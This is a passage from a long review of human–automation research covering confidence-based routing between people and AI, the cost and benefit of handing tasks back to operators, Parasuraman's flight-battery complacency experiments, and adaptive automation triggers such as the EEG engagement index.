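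The opportunity to gain from routing also depends on how much the person's and the AI's errors overlap. If they fail on exactly the same cases, routing can't improve accuracy. If their errors were independent, the person would be right on 76% of the AI's 12 errors, or about 9. In the table the person is right on only 6, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

Routing cases between people and an AI can't raise accuracy above the AI's own by more than the AI's error rate. If the AI errs in 12% of cases, routing might add several percentage points, but if it errs once in 10,000, even a perfect router can add at most a hundredth of a point. Routing would therefore add almost no accuracy near the reliability that Zerilli and colleagues required for full automation. For this reason, Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes.

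### Why good calibration is not enough

The AI in the table is right 88% of the time. If it reports 88% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for routing. Any threshold below 88% leaves every case with the AI, and any above it sends every case to the person.

An AI that reports 99% confidence in all its right answers and 98% in all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, since every answer it is 98% sure of is wrong. But if the person takes every case where the AI's confidence is below 98.5%, they get exactly the 12 cases that the AI gets wrong. This would be as accurate as perfect routing, because the 6 cases that both get wrong would be wrong whoever took them, so sending them to the person only takes up the person's time.

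A threshold router therefore needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 for the confidence that Anthropic's Sonnet model stated and 0.68 for Gemini's.

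Engineers often improve calibration by rescaling the scores, such as by changing every 0.95 to 0.80. This corrects overconfidence, but if the scores stay in the same order, it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling reduced the average calibration error but did not necessarily make wrong answers easier to identify. The routers they tested added almost nothing on average.

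The rule used in learning to defer compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's, so calibration still matters. If the AI reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, the router will give it cases that should go to a person who is right 90% of the time. The router also needs a good estimate of the person's accuracy, which may be harder to get. When Shi and colleagues used agreement among human raters to measure the raters' confidence, its AUROC was only 0.64.

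Routing by confidence gives people the cases that are difficult for the AI, which are better practice than the easy parts that Zerilli and colleagues' switching rule tends to hand over. But when the AI is confident and wrong, the case never reaches a person, and averages can hide this. If people also check the confident answers, they are again monitoring a reliable machine.

### When neglect is rational

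Checking takes effort, so a sensible person does not check everything. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 60% of errors, and each missed error takes 100 minutes to fix. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, a check saves only 0.6 minutes on average, and the person would do better to skip it. Here, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 1.7%.

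Economists call this kind of neglect rational inattention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who review code written by AI. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is rational even for a reviewer who means to be careful. The paper describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. Both changes make a check more worthwhile in the calculation above.

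A choice that is rational for the reviewer may still be bad for everyone else. If a missed error wastes 100 minutes, but the reviewer loses only 10 of them and a customer loses the rest, the reviewer has a reason to stop checking once the error rate falls below about 17%. This may be part of why accountability reduced automation bias in the study by Skitka and colleagues, since people who have to answer for errors bear more of the consequences.

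*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats checking as a choice separate from using the AI. The simulated people can work alone, use the AI's answer unchecked, or use it and check it, and they update their beliefs about the AI based on the results. Overreliance spreads when they switch from checking the AI's answers to using them unchecked.

Beliefs about the AI's error rate can also go out of date. Someone who stopped checking when the AI erred in 1% of cases may not notice when the rate rises to 5%, unless they see the consequences. Occasional checks therefore have some value even when they find no errors, because they show whether the rate has changed. The simple calculation leaves out this benefit, so following it leads to too little checking.

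Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used the idea of optimal sampling to argue that researchers had been too quick to diagnose complacency. An operator cannot watch several displays at once and has to sample them, glancing at each from time to time. The best sampling rate for each display depends on how quickly it changes and how serious it would be to miss an event. In their view, an operator is complacent only if they look less often than the best possible observer would. Even that observer will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault comes and goes, so a missed fault does not prove complacency.

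People seem to adjust their glances to what they are watching. In a classic study by Senders, five people watched six dials and looked more often at those whose pointers moved faster. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated and extended the study with modern eye-tracking equipment.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) applied the same approach to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the one with the lowest. In their model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it inefficiently but became more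 efficient over time. They argued that this improvement does not fit complacency, which should grow as trust builds.

Their result seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which operators should check a more reliable AI less often. How often they should check depends on their goal. An operator who must catch every fault has to check just as often even as faults become rarer, while one who weighs the effort of each check against the errors it is likely to catch should check less. A researcher has to specify which goal an operator had before calling that operator complacent.

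Operators may also neglect checks out of habit rather than calculation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. The network reproduced the basic complacency effect and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator. A spell of manual work might break a habit of neglect, but it would reduce calculated neglect only by changing something in the calculation, for example by making checks quicker for a person who already knows the state of the plant.

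### The price of handing cases back

A simple model shows roughly how much switching reduces performance when the person is worse than the machine. All its numbers are invented, though the two detection rates are of the same order as those measured in simulator experiments.

An AI decides every case, and a person who has grown complacent checks its answers and catches 33% of its errors. The organisation then hands back a tenth of the cases for the person to decide alone. This makes the person more alert, so they catch 60% of the AI's errors in the rest. They err in 5% of the cases they decide alone, and nobody catches those errors.

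For example, an AI that errs in 2% of cases makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases without hand-back. The person catches 66 of them, leaving 134. With hand-back, the person decides 1,000 of the cases and gets 50 wrong. The AI decides the other 9,000 and gets 180 wrong, of which the person catches 108, leaving 72. The total is 122 errors, so the final error rate falls from 1.34% to 1.22%.

If the AI improves until it errs in only 0.5% of cases, about 34 errors per 10,000 cases remain without hand-back. With hand-back, the person still makes 50 errors, and 18 of the AI's errors get through. Handing cases back therefore doubles the final error rate, from about 0.34% to 0.68%.

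If *e* is the AI's error rate, the final error rate is 0.67*e* without hand-back and 0.36*e* + 0.5% with it. The two are equal when 0.31*e* = 0.5%, or when *e* is about 1.6%. Practice adds 0.5 percentage points to the final rate however good the AI is, while its benefit shrinks as the AI's error rate falls.

Zerilli and colleagues would allow switching only where the person and the machine are about equally good, but the model suggests this is sometimes too strict. At an AI error rate of 2%, the person errs two and a half times as often as the AI, yet handing back a tenth of the cases still lowers the final error rate because the person is more alert on the rest. The model does support not switching when the AI is nearly perfect. If the AI errs once in 10,000 cases, handing back a tenth of the cases would raise the final error rate about 75-fold.

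These results depend on several assumptions:

- The handed-back cases are of average difficulty.
- When the person catches an AI error they always correct it, and they never spoil a right answer.
- All errors do equal harm.
- The detection rates are the same however often the AI errs.
- The person's own error rate stays at 5%.

With an AI error rate of 0.5%, hand-back would not reduce total errors even if the fourth assumption were relaxed. Without hand-back, a complacent person who caught none of the AI's errors would leave only 0.5% of cases wrong. The person's own mistakes in the handed-back cases already add up to that much, before counting any that the AI makes in the rest.

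Other changes move the break-even point more. It falls to about 0.65% if the person errs in 2% of cases instead of 5%, and rises to about 3.8% if practice raises detection only to 40%. If handing back a twentieth of the cases kept the person as alert as handing back a tenth, it would be about 0.9%. An organisation should therefore look for the smallest amount of practice that keeps people alert.

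Having the AI check the practice cases can also reduce the errors that practice adds. The person decides first, without seeing the AI's answer, and the system then flags any disagreement for someone to review. If this catches 80% of the person's errors, their final error rate on these cases falls from 5% to 1%, and the error rate added by practice falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The break-even point drops to about 0.3%.

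| AI's error rate | Final errors, no hand-back | A tenth handed back | A tenth handed back, AI also checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.34% | 1.22% | 0.82% |
| 1% | 0.67% | 0.86% | 0.46% |
| 0.5% | 0.34% | 0.68% | 0.28% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.54% | 0.14% |

Checking people's decisions against the AI's might also make the practice more useful. Bainbridge held that operators develop working knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on how well it worked. A person who decides alone may never learn which decisions were wrong unless they see where the AI disagreed. Some disagreements will turn out to be the AI's errors, which gives the organisation a running estimate of how often the AI fails.

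The 80% figure may be optimistic, however. The AI cannot catch an error that it also makes, and the person may give in when the AI disagrees, even if their own answer was right. They may also take less care if they know the AI will check their work. In that case the practice would do little to keep them alert, and the 60% detection rate would fall too.

### Skill that changes with use

The fifth assumption, that the person always errs in 5% of cases, is probably the least realistic, because skills fade with disuse. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) uses a meta-analysis of 53 studies to fit a curve for this loss, which is quick at first and then levels off. Cognitive skills reach half of their eventual loss after about 48 days, and physical skills after about 106. The paper also reports that airline pilots' manual flying depends far more on how much they have recently flown by hand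 than on their total experience.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, a paper mainly about liability law, estimates how much work people must do themselves to keep their skills constant. People gain skill by working through cases in which the AI fails, and lose it when they merely approve the output. Let *h* be the share of cases they work through, *π* the AI's failure rate, *φ* how much they learn from a failure and *γ* how fast unused skill fades. Skill stays constant when the gain, *hφπ*, equals the loss, (1 − *h*)*γ*. Solving for *h* gives

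*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

As *π* falls, *h* rises, so people must do more of the work themselves when the AI is more reliable. Bauer puts the share at 75% for software development, assuming the AI fails in 30% of cases, and at 92% for radiology, assuming it fails in 10%. With radiology's rates of learning and forgetting, radiologists would have to work through about 99% of cases if the AI failed in 1%. If that were right, handing back a tenth of cases would do little to preserve skill, and the AI would save hardly any work.

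The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist who reads a scan from scratch presumably learns something even when the AI would have read it correctly. If radiologists learn a tenth as much from such a case as from a failure, the required share in radiology falls from 92% to about 86%. If they learn just as much, the share falls to about 53% and no longer depends on the AI's reliability. Bauer chose the rates to fit published evidence and did not measure them, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

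As Jain and colleagues point out, the standard method for learning to defer assumes that a person's accuracy on each type of case never changes. Mou and colleagues instead let the person's chance of being right vary over time. They cite a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms, and the share of cancer-free scans they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their router sends a person fewer cases when that person's recent record worsens. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) similarly allows experts to drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing, and to become unavailable.

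These routers can respond to a tired radiologist, but they treat the change in accuracy as independent of where they send the cases. A router can itself cause skill to fade, however, by reducing practice. For example, a router might start by sending a radiologist the 20% of scans on which the radiologist does better than the AI. With less practice than before, the radiologist gets worse and is soon better on only 15%. The router then sends only those scans, which reduces practice further. Each step is the best choice for the current cases, but the radiologist may eventually be no better than the AI on any scans. A router that tracks accuracy closely would reach that point sooner, because it would respond to lost skill as it does to tiredness, by sending less work.

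The router's record of the person also becomes less informative as this happens. In the system that Mou and colleagues built, the router records whether the person was right only in cases it sent to them. Otherwise it carries forward the last result, which is older when the person gets fewer cases.

To avoid this, a router would have to account for how each allocation affects people's later skill. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, note that earlier research defined complementarity only for a single step. They propose judging people and AI over a whole sequence of work, in which each result can depend on all earlier ones. By that standard, it could be worth giving a person a case that the AI would have decided better. Deciding when to do so requires knowing how quickly people gain and lose skill in the particular job, and Chen and colleagues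 list the scarcity of long-term studies among the main obstacles.

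## Simulator experiments on missed failures and on handing the task back

The model of hand-back assumed that a complacent person catches 33% of a machine's errors and that a period of practice raises this to 60%. Rates like these come from experiments that Raja Parasuraman and others ran around 1990, mostly at the Catholic University of America in Washington. The experiments give good evidence that people neglect an automated task when they have other work to do, but there is weaker evidence that briefly returning the task to them helps.

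### The flight-task battery

The simplified cockpit with the four engine gauges is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a program by J. R. Comstock and R. J. Arnegard that NASA's Langley Research Center published. In its tracking task, the joystick controls the target's speed rather than its position, so the volunteer has to keep correcting. In the fuel task, the volunteer has to keep two main tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from several supply tanks, while flow rates vary and a pump occasionally stops for a minute.

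Researchers score the gauge task by the share of faults participants catch and how long they take to respond. They score the tracking and fuel tasks by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared deviation from the target. Because the deviations are squared, one large drift can count for more than several small ones.

When a volunteer presses the right key for a faulty gauge, the pointer jumps back to the middle and stays still for a second and a half. If the volunteer misses the fault, it clears after ten seconds with no message. People who have stopped looking at the gauges therefore don't find out how much they are missing and have little reason to start looking again.

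### Constant and varying reliability

In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues reported an experiment in which 24 adults aged 19 to 43 did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand for four half-hour sessions while a computer monitored the gauges. For half of the volunteers, the computer's success rate stayed constant, at 14 of every 16 faults caught for some and 9 of every 16 for the rest. For the other half, the computer switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

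In the first ten minutes, the two groups caught similar shares of the faults the computer missed, but they differed in every ten-minute block after that. Within about 40 minutes, volunteers whose computer varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its misses, while those whose computer had constant reliability continued to catch a low share. In their journal article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported averages of 82% with varying reliability and 33% with constant reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson, who built the sampling model of attention, later repeated the comparison and also found that people caught more failures when reliability varied.

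Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which holds that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens if the device behaves the same way each time. The simulated network in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also reproduced the effect of constancy without forming views of devices, so ordinary learning from repetition may be enough to explain the result.

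Detection rates did not differ significantly between volunteers with the good constant computer and those with the poor one, which surprised the researchers. A volunteer with the poor one had seven faults to catch every ten minutes, and at a 33% detection rate would have missed nearly five. Each of these subgroups had only about six people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. But May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) then looked for a level of reliability so low that complacency disappears, and didn't find one.

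That counts against using a tool so weak that nobody would trust it blindly. The table gives rough estimates of how well person and computer perform together, based on the detection rates. It applies the 33% rate to both computers whose reliability stayed constant. Its first row uses the roughly 75% of faults that volunteers caught when they did all three tasks by hand.

| Who looks after the gauges | Faults the computer catches | Faults the person catches | Total out of 16 |
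|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 12 | 12 (75%) |
| Good constant computer, with backup | 14 | 0.7 | 14.7 (92%) |
| Poor constant computer, with backup | 9 | 2.3 | 11.3 (71%) |
| Alternating computer, with backup | 11.5 | 3.7 | 15.2 (95%) |

On these figures, a complacent person with a good computer still catches far more faults than a person alone. A person with the poor computer does slightly worse than a person alone, because the computer catches just over half of the faults and the person stops looking for the rest. The volunteers at the gauges had no chance to learn from the computer's mistakes, but people might learn to distrust a poor tool in a job where its mistakes come back to them.

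The alternating computer gives the best results, although on average it catches fewer faults than the good constant one. A gain of three percentage points would hardly justify making a machine worse half the time, but the gap grew when Parasuraman and colleagues switched off the automatic detection without warning for the last 20 minutes. The volunteers then had to find all sixteen faults in each ten minutes themselves. Those used to a constant computer improved, but still did worse than those used to the alternating one.

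The group with the changeable computer monitored better and did no worse at the tracking and fuel tasks. This helps to answer Moray and Inagaki's objection that an operator who misses a fault may have been dividing attention sensibly. If the volunteers with the constant computer could have watched the gauges more without neglecting anything else, they were probably watching them too little. They may have been saving effort, though, which the scores don't measure. They had also been told to concentrate on tracking and fuel.

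### Why other work matters

In a second experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers only the automated gauges to monitor, and detection of the computer's failures rose to nearly 100%. People doing all three tasks by hand caught about 75% of faults. Detection fell to about a third only when volunteers had other work to do while a computer handled the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

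In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes, between two ten-minute stretches in which volunteers did all three by hand, and repeated this four times. Volunteers tracked better when the computer took over the gauges or the fuel, and they caught more gauge faults when it took over one of the other tasks. They evidently gave the freed attention to their remaining tasks, though the gain shrank with practice.

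The volunteers paid much less attention to what the computer was doing. The researchers had planted small slips in the automated task, such as a slow drift of the target or a late response to a faulty pump. When asked afterwards, volunteers reported 50% of the slips in the tracking task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. They didn't have to act on the slips and may have forgotten some, so these figures are only a rough guide to what they saw.

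Failures in these experiments were frequent. To simulate a more reliable machine, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave 36 volunteers a single failure in a 30-minute session. Volunteers who also had the tracking and fuel tasks were less likely to notice the failure than those who only watched the gauges, and they were less likely to notice it if it came late in the session than if it came early. Each volunteer supplies only one result in this design, a hit or a miss, so the estimates are imprecise. If half of 36 people notice a failure, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and it is wider for any subgroup.

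One earlier experiment found no loss of detection. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each aircraft labeled with its altitude. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, and any label in which three Xs had replaced the altitude. For half of the students, a computer announced the aircraft at matching altitudes. It failed twice, once in the first half-hour and once near the end.

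Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. Every conflict the students missed came in the last half-hour, when they caught 15 of 20 with the aid and 16 of 20 without it.

The aid did slow students down at its first failure. They took 28 seconds on average to notice it, compared with 14 seconds for students without the aid. By the end, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds. The gap narrowed because the unaided students had become slower, while those with the aid hardly changed. Both groups were much more bored and tired by then.

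The students had 90 seconds to notice each conflict, whereas volunteers at the gauges had ten, so a delay that still left time to catch a conflict on the radar screen could have meant a miss on the gauges. The radar task also gave the students a reason to keep looking at the part the computer handled, because they had to read the altitude labels to find the Xs, which the computer didn't announce. In the flight battery, nobody needs to look at the gauges to track the target or pump fuel. If this explains the result, designers could make neglect less likely by giving people work that requires the same information the machine uses, though Thackray and Touchstone did not test that.

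### What this means for dividing a task

If a person still has to watch the automated part of a divided task, they work under the same conditions in which volunteers missed two-thirds of the computer's failures. If they catch only a third of the machine's errors, a machine with an error rate one-third lower would do as well with nobody watching it. An organisation that can make that improvement could free the person from watching, provided the remaining errors are acceptable. To match a more attentive person who catches 55% of the errors, it would have to cut the machine's error rate by more than half.

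Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, looked at where to divide a task between pilots and a computer. In a simulator built from the body of a crop-spraying plane, twelve pilots steered along a displayed path, responded to warning lights and gauges, and searched the ground for targets shaped like cubes, spheres or pyramids, each requiring a particular weapon. The pilots always handled the steering and gauges manually. Under full automation the computer found each target, chose the weapon and fired. Under partial automation it found and identified the target, but the pilot checked the choice and fired.

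The pilots steered most accurately under full automation, less accurately under partial automation, and least accurately when they did everything by hand. They responded to the gauges in 3.28 seconds on average under partial automation, compared with 3.81 seconds under full automation. Hancock took this as some support for keeping the pilot involved and leaving the decision to fire with the pilot.

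It is weak support. With twelve pilots, the half-second difference only just reached statistical significance, and neither kind of automation differed significantly on the gauges from manual work. The cause of the difference is also unclear. Hancock had warned the pilots that after the fully automated run they would have to say how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. They therefore had to watch the targets and keep count while doing their other work, which could have slowed them down.

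On that reading, the result fits the gauge experiments quite well, because watching the machine do part of a task is still work for the person. Testing whether full automation itself slows pilots would require another run in which they could ignore the targets completely.

Hancock's pilots noticed the computer's mistakes. On the last target of each automated run, the computer chose the wrong weapon, and under full automation only one pilot failed to report it. This seems to contradict the finding that busy people neglect an automated task, but the short runs and the pilots' knowledge that a question was coming may explain the difference. Each run lasted only six minutes, whereas neglect in the gauge experiments became apparent after about 20 minutes.

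### Giving the gauges back for ten minutes

If an automated task needs watching, the remaining remedy is to return it to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the flight battery over three half-hour sessions. One group kept the automated gauges throughout. Another group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes of automation. Volunteers in a further group took over at that point only if they had been missing too many failures. Everyone who took over the gauges returned them to the computer afterwards.

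All the groups caught few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, both groups with a hand-back rule caught significantly more than the group without one, even though the computer was again handling the gauges.

The numbers come from an earlier account in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, edited by Morrison (1993), a collection of conference papers from a US Navy research programme. The 18 volunteers, an average of six per group, were not pilots. Before the hand-back, they caught about 35% of the computer's failures. In the first ten minutes after it, the hand-back groups caught about 60%, compared with roughly 30% for those who had kept the automation. The advantage then shrank over the remaining blocks.

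The benefit was therefore large at first but began to fade within half an hour. One of the papers also gives the overall benefit as "about 62%". This is probably a relative gain rather than an average detection rate, since detection started at about 60% and then declined.

The volunteers in the third group took the gauges back because they had been doing badly, and people selected during a bad spell tend to improve anyway. That doesn't explain the improvement in the group where everyone took the gauges back, which was about as large. Chance is harder to rule out with groups this small, but the later journal paper and a separate test with pilots had similar results.

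It is less clear why handing the task back works. Ten minutes of manual work may have reminded volunteers what a fault looks like, broken a habit of ignoring the gauges, or suggested that the experimenters cared about them. The design can't separate these explanations because the group that kept the automation had no comparable interruption. The benefit faded within half an hour, which counts against a lasting gain in skill. A comparison group that was reminded to check the gauges but did no manual work would show whether the practice matters. If a reminder worked as well, it would take much less time.

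### What the ten minutes cost

The detection rates cover only the faults that the computer missed. They exclude the ten minutes when the person monitored the gauges alone and could miss any of the sixteen faults.

Suppose 16 faults occur every ten minutes and the computer catches 14 of them. A person who takes over for ten minutes catches about 75% by hand and so misses four. Had the computer kept monitoring the gauges, and a complacent person caught 30% of the two faults it missed, only 1.4 would have got through. The hand-back therefore adds 2.6 missed faults. Afterwards, raising the person's detection rate from 30% to 60% prevents 0.6 missed faults every ten minutes. Even if this benefit didn't fade over the remaining 40 minutes, it would prevent only 2.4 missed faults, slightly fewer than the hand-back added. If it fades, the net increase in missed faults is larger.

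If the computer catches only 9 of every 16 faults, the result reverses. The number of missed faults falls from 4.9 to 4 during the hand-back itself, and by another 2.1 in each ten minutes afterwards. This agrees with the model of hand-back, in which practice is worthwhile only when the machine errs often. Here too, the computer could reduce the number of faults missed during the manual spell by checking the person's work.

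The same collection describes an attempt to make the benefit last. Volunteers took back the gauges twice, in the fifth and eighth ten-minute blocks. They were better at detecting the computer's failures after the hand-backs than before, and better than volunteers who never took the gauges back. The researchers thought repeated hand-backs might essentially remove poor monitoring indefinitely.

Two hand-backs are not much evidence that the method would keep working indefinitely. It would also require a lot of manual work, since making one ten-minute block in every three manual means the person does a third of the work by hand. In the model, that share was a tenth, and the machine's break-even error rate was about 1.6%. Raising the share to a third, with the other figures unchanged, would raise the break-even rate to about 4%. Shorter or less frequent manual spells might work as well, but these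 experiments used only ten-minute ones.

Handing the gauges back didn't seem to disrupt the volunteers' work. In the experiment with repeated ten-minute switches, people did about as well when they returned to manual control as before the automation. Bainbridge's worry that operators need time to get a feel for the plant may not apply to a gauge they can read at a glance. It probably applies more to tasks like fuel management, where the right action depends on what has happened so far.

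### Pilots

Pilots were complacent too, not just students. One of the papers in the collection that Morrison edited compares eight pilots with twelve nonpilots. The pilots caught about 70% of gauge faults by hand and about 55% of the computer's failures under automation. Among people without flying experience in the related experiment, detection fell from about 75% to 32%. The pilots therefore lost about a fifth of their detection rate, compared with more than half for people without flying experience.

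Eight pilots are too few to establish the size of that difference. If it is real, flying experience may make the tracking and fuel tasks easier and leave more attention for the gauges, or pilots may be in the habit of scanning their instruments. In either case, the 33% figure may be too low for trained professionals. Using it in the hand-back model would then exaggerate how much practice can help, because people who already catch 55% of failures have less room to improve.

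Pilots also benefited from hand-back. In another comparison, two groups did equally well before one of them took the gauges back for ten minutes, and that group did significantly better afterwards than the other. A review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concluded that adaptive automation helps operators to recognise and recover from automation failures, but called the research limited.

Even with pilots as participants, a desktop simulator differs from a working cockpit. A later experiment appears in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). Its designers called the standard gauge task "somewhat artificial" and replaced it with a version of the engine display in modern airliners. The participants were 24 pilots recruited from a university. Their average age was about 28, and only ten were qualified to fly by instruments. Like the earlier experiments,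 this one used a single engine task and sessions measured in minutes.

### Rare failures and slow changes

The machines that Zerilli and colleagues would leave unwatched fail far less often than any computer in these experiments. The flight battery produces 96 gauge faults an hour. If the computer missed one in 10,000, a volunteer would have to sit at the screen for about 104 hours, on average, to encounter one failure. No laboratory can collect many results that way, so researchers can make failures more common, as most of these experiments did, or test many people on one failure each, as Molloy and Parasuraman did.

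Detection should fall further when failures are rarer, because people have less reason to look for them. It is harder to predict how rarity would change the effect of handing the task back. Volunteers who returned from ten minutes of manual work soon met more of the computer's failures, and each one they caught rewarded them for looking. Where failures are months apart, a newly alert person would look, find nothing, and perhaps stop looking sooner than the volunteers did. Catch trials could supply the missing rewards.

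Sessions of 90 minutes or two hours are also too short to show what happens to skill, which takes weeks or months to fade, and a volunteer who learned the gauge task that morning has little skill to lose. The hand-back experiments therefore measured only attention. They don't show whether ten minutes of manual work, repeated every shift for a year, would keep an operator able to take over in an emergency, or whether people would come to treat the hand-back as routine. The volunteers were handed the task once or twice, while this was still new to them, and missing a fault had no consequences for anyone.

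## Experiments on what triggers a switch and who decides

One group in the hand-back experiments took over the gauges at a fixed time, whatever state they were in. An adaptive system tries to choose a better time, while an adaptable system lets the person choose. Experiments so far have found little evidence that well-timed switches improve performance more than the same switches at arbitrary times. They have shown more clearly that who makes the switch affects workload and how well people know what the automation is doing.

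A switch can take work from an overloaded operator or give work back to one who has stopped paying attention. Giving work back is the remedy for complacency, but several of these experiments tested taking work away instead.

### Five kinds of trigger

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists five kinds of trigger for a switch: events, measured performance, models of the operator, bodily signals, and combinations of these.

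The simplest trigger is an event. For example, a military aircraft could turn on all its defences whenever it begins a particular attack manoeuvre. Pilots can learn the rule in advance and plan around it. But designers have to foresee every event that matters, and the aircraft responds the same way whether or not the pilot is coping.

A performance trigger responds to how well the person is doing. In the vehicle experiment, software counted how many of four changes on a map the operator had noticed, and provided help if the score was below half. Because four is a small sample, an operator who notices 60% of changes in the long run will still notice fewer than two about 18% of the time, and so get help without needing it. One who notices only 30% will notice two or more about 35% of the time, and get no help. A longer count would be more accurate, but the help would come later. It isn't clear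 that a performance trigger works better than a timed one, since the two worked about equally well in the 1996 hand-back experiment.

A model of the operator predicts workload from the tasks in progress, without measuring the person. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, published by a US Army laboratory in November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues modelled the workload of all 192 combinations of tasks in a version of the flight battery. Their software estimated workload for the past ten seconds and the next five, and chose the task whose transfer would help most. Such a model predicts the same workload for a novice and an expert. This one could predict the next five seconds only because the experimenters had scripted the session.

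Bodily signals include heart rate, pupil size and brain activity. They suit monitoring jobs because a person watching a system may go for long periods without doing anything that software could score. But the signals are noisy and differ between people and situations.

Some systems combine triggers to try to compensate for the weaknesses of each one. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined a measure of blood oxygen in the brain with the pilot's gaze and progress through a checklist. Using several signals makes the system harder for the person to predict, and the designer has to decide what happens when the signals conflict.

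### The engagement index

The best-studied bodily trigger is an index that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome developed in 1995 from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and measures the power in each: theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). The formula is

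engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta).

Beta activity tends to be stronger when people are alert and busy, and alpha and theta activity when they are relaxed or drowsy, so a higher index should mean more engagement. If beta makes up 20% of the power and alpha and theta 25% each, the index is 20 × 20/50 = 8. If beta then falls to 15% and alpha rises to 30%, the index drops to 20 × 15/55, or about 5.5.

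The software recalculates the index every two seconds, using the last 20 seconds of data. Each update replaces only a tenth of the data, so a momentary lapse hardly moves the index, but a lasting change takes several seconds to show.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used this index to move the joystick tracking task between students and a computer. They used each student's average over 20 minutes of practice as a baseline. When engagement fell below the baseline, the system returned the task to the student, and when engagement rose above it, the computer took over.

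Only the tracking task switched between the student and the computer. The computer handled the gauges throughout and left either 10% or 35% of the faults for the student to catch. The experiment therefore tested whether switching one task at the right moments would improve attention to another task that stayed automated.

### Yoked controls

An adaptive system switches a task between the person and the automation at moments meant to suit the person. Comparing it with a fixed division of work can't show whether the switching or its timing matters. To separate the two, Bailey and colleagues used yoked controls. Each student in the control group received the same switches, at the same times, as a partner in the adaptive group, regardless of the control student's own brain activity. Both students had the same amount of automation and the same number of interruptions.

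In a second experiment, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted the computer to do the tracking for ten seconds. Each had a yoked partner, who got the same breaks without asking for them. The analysis of each experiment included 36 of its 40 recruits. The table gives the averages.

| | Adaptive | Yoked to adaptive | Adaptable | Yoked to adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge failures caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
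| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

In the first experiment, the adaptive group did not differ significantly from its yoked partners on any of these measures. It caught somewhat more gauge failures but did slightly worse at tracking and fuel, so the students may have divided their attention differently.

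The one encouraging result was that, on the adaptive system, students whom a questionnaire had identified as prone to complacency had about as much situation awareness as everyone else. To measure this, the screen went blank at the end of each 15-minute trial, and students had to report the readings on five displays. Overall, complacency-prone students recalled about 55% of the readings, compared with 73% for the others, and the gap was mainly in the yoked group.

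Bailey and colleagues had predicted this, which makes it more credible. But they tested for fifteen effects on each of five measures, and about four of those 75 effects would reach the usual 5% level by chance. Their follow-up test found that complacency-prone yoked students did worse than less complacency-prone students in both groups. It did not directly establish that complacency-prone students did worse in the yoked group than on the adaptive system, which is the comparison that matters most here.

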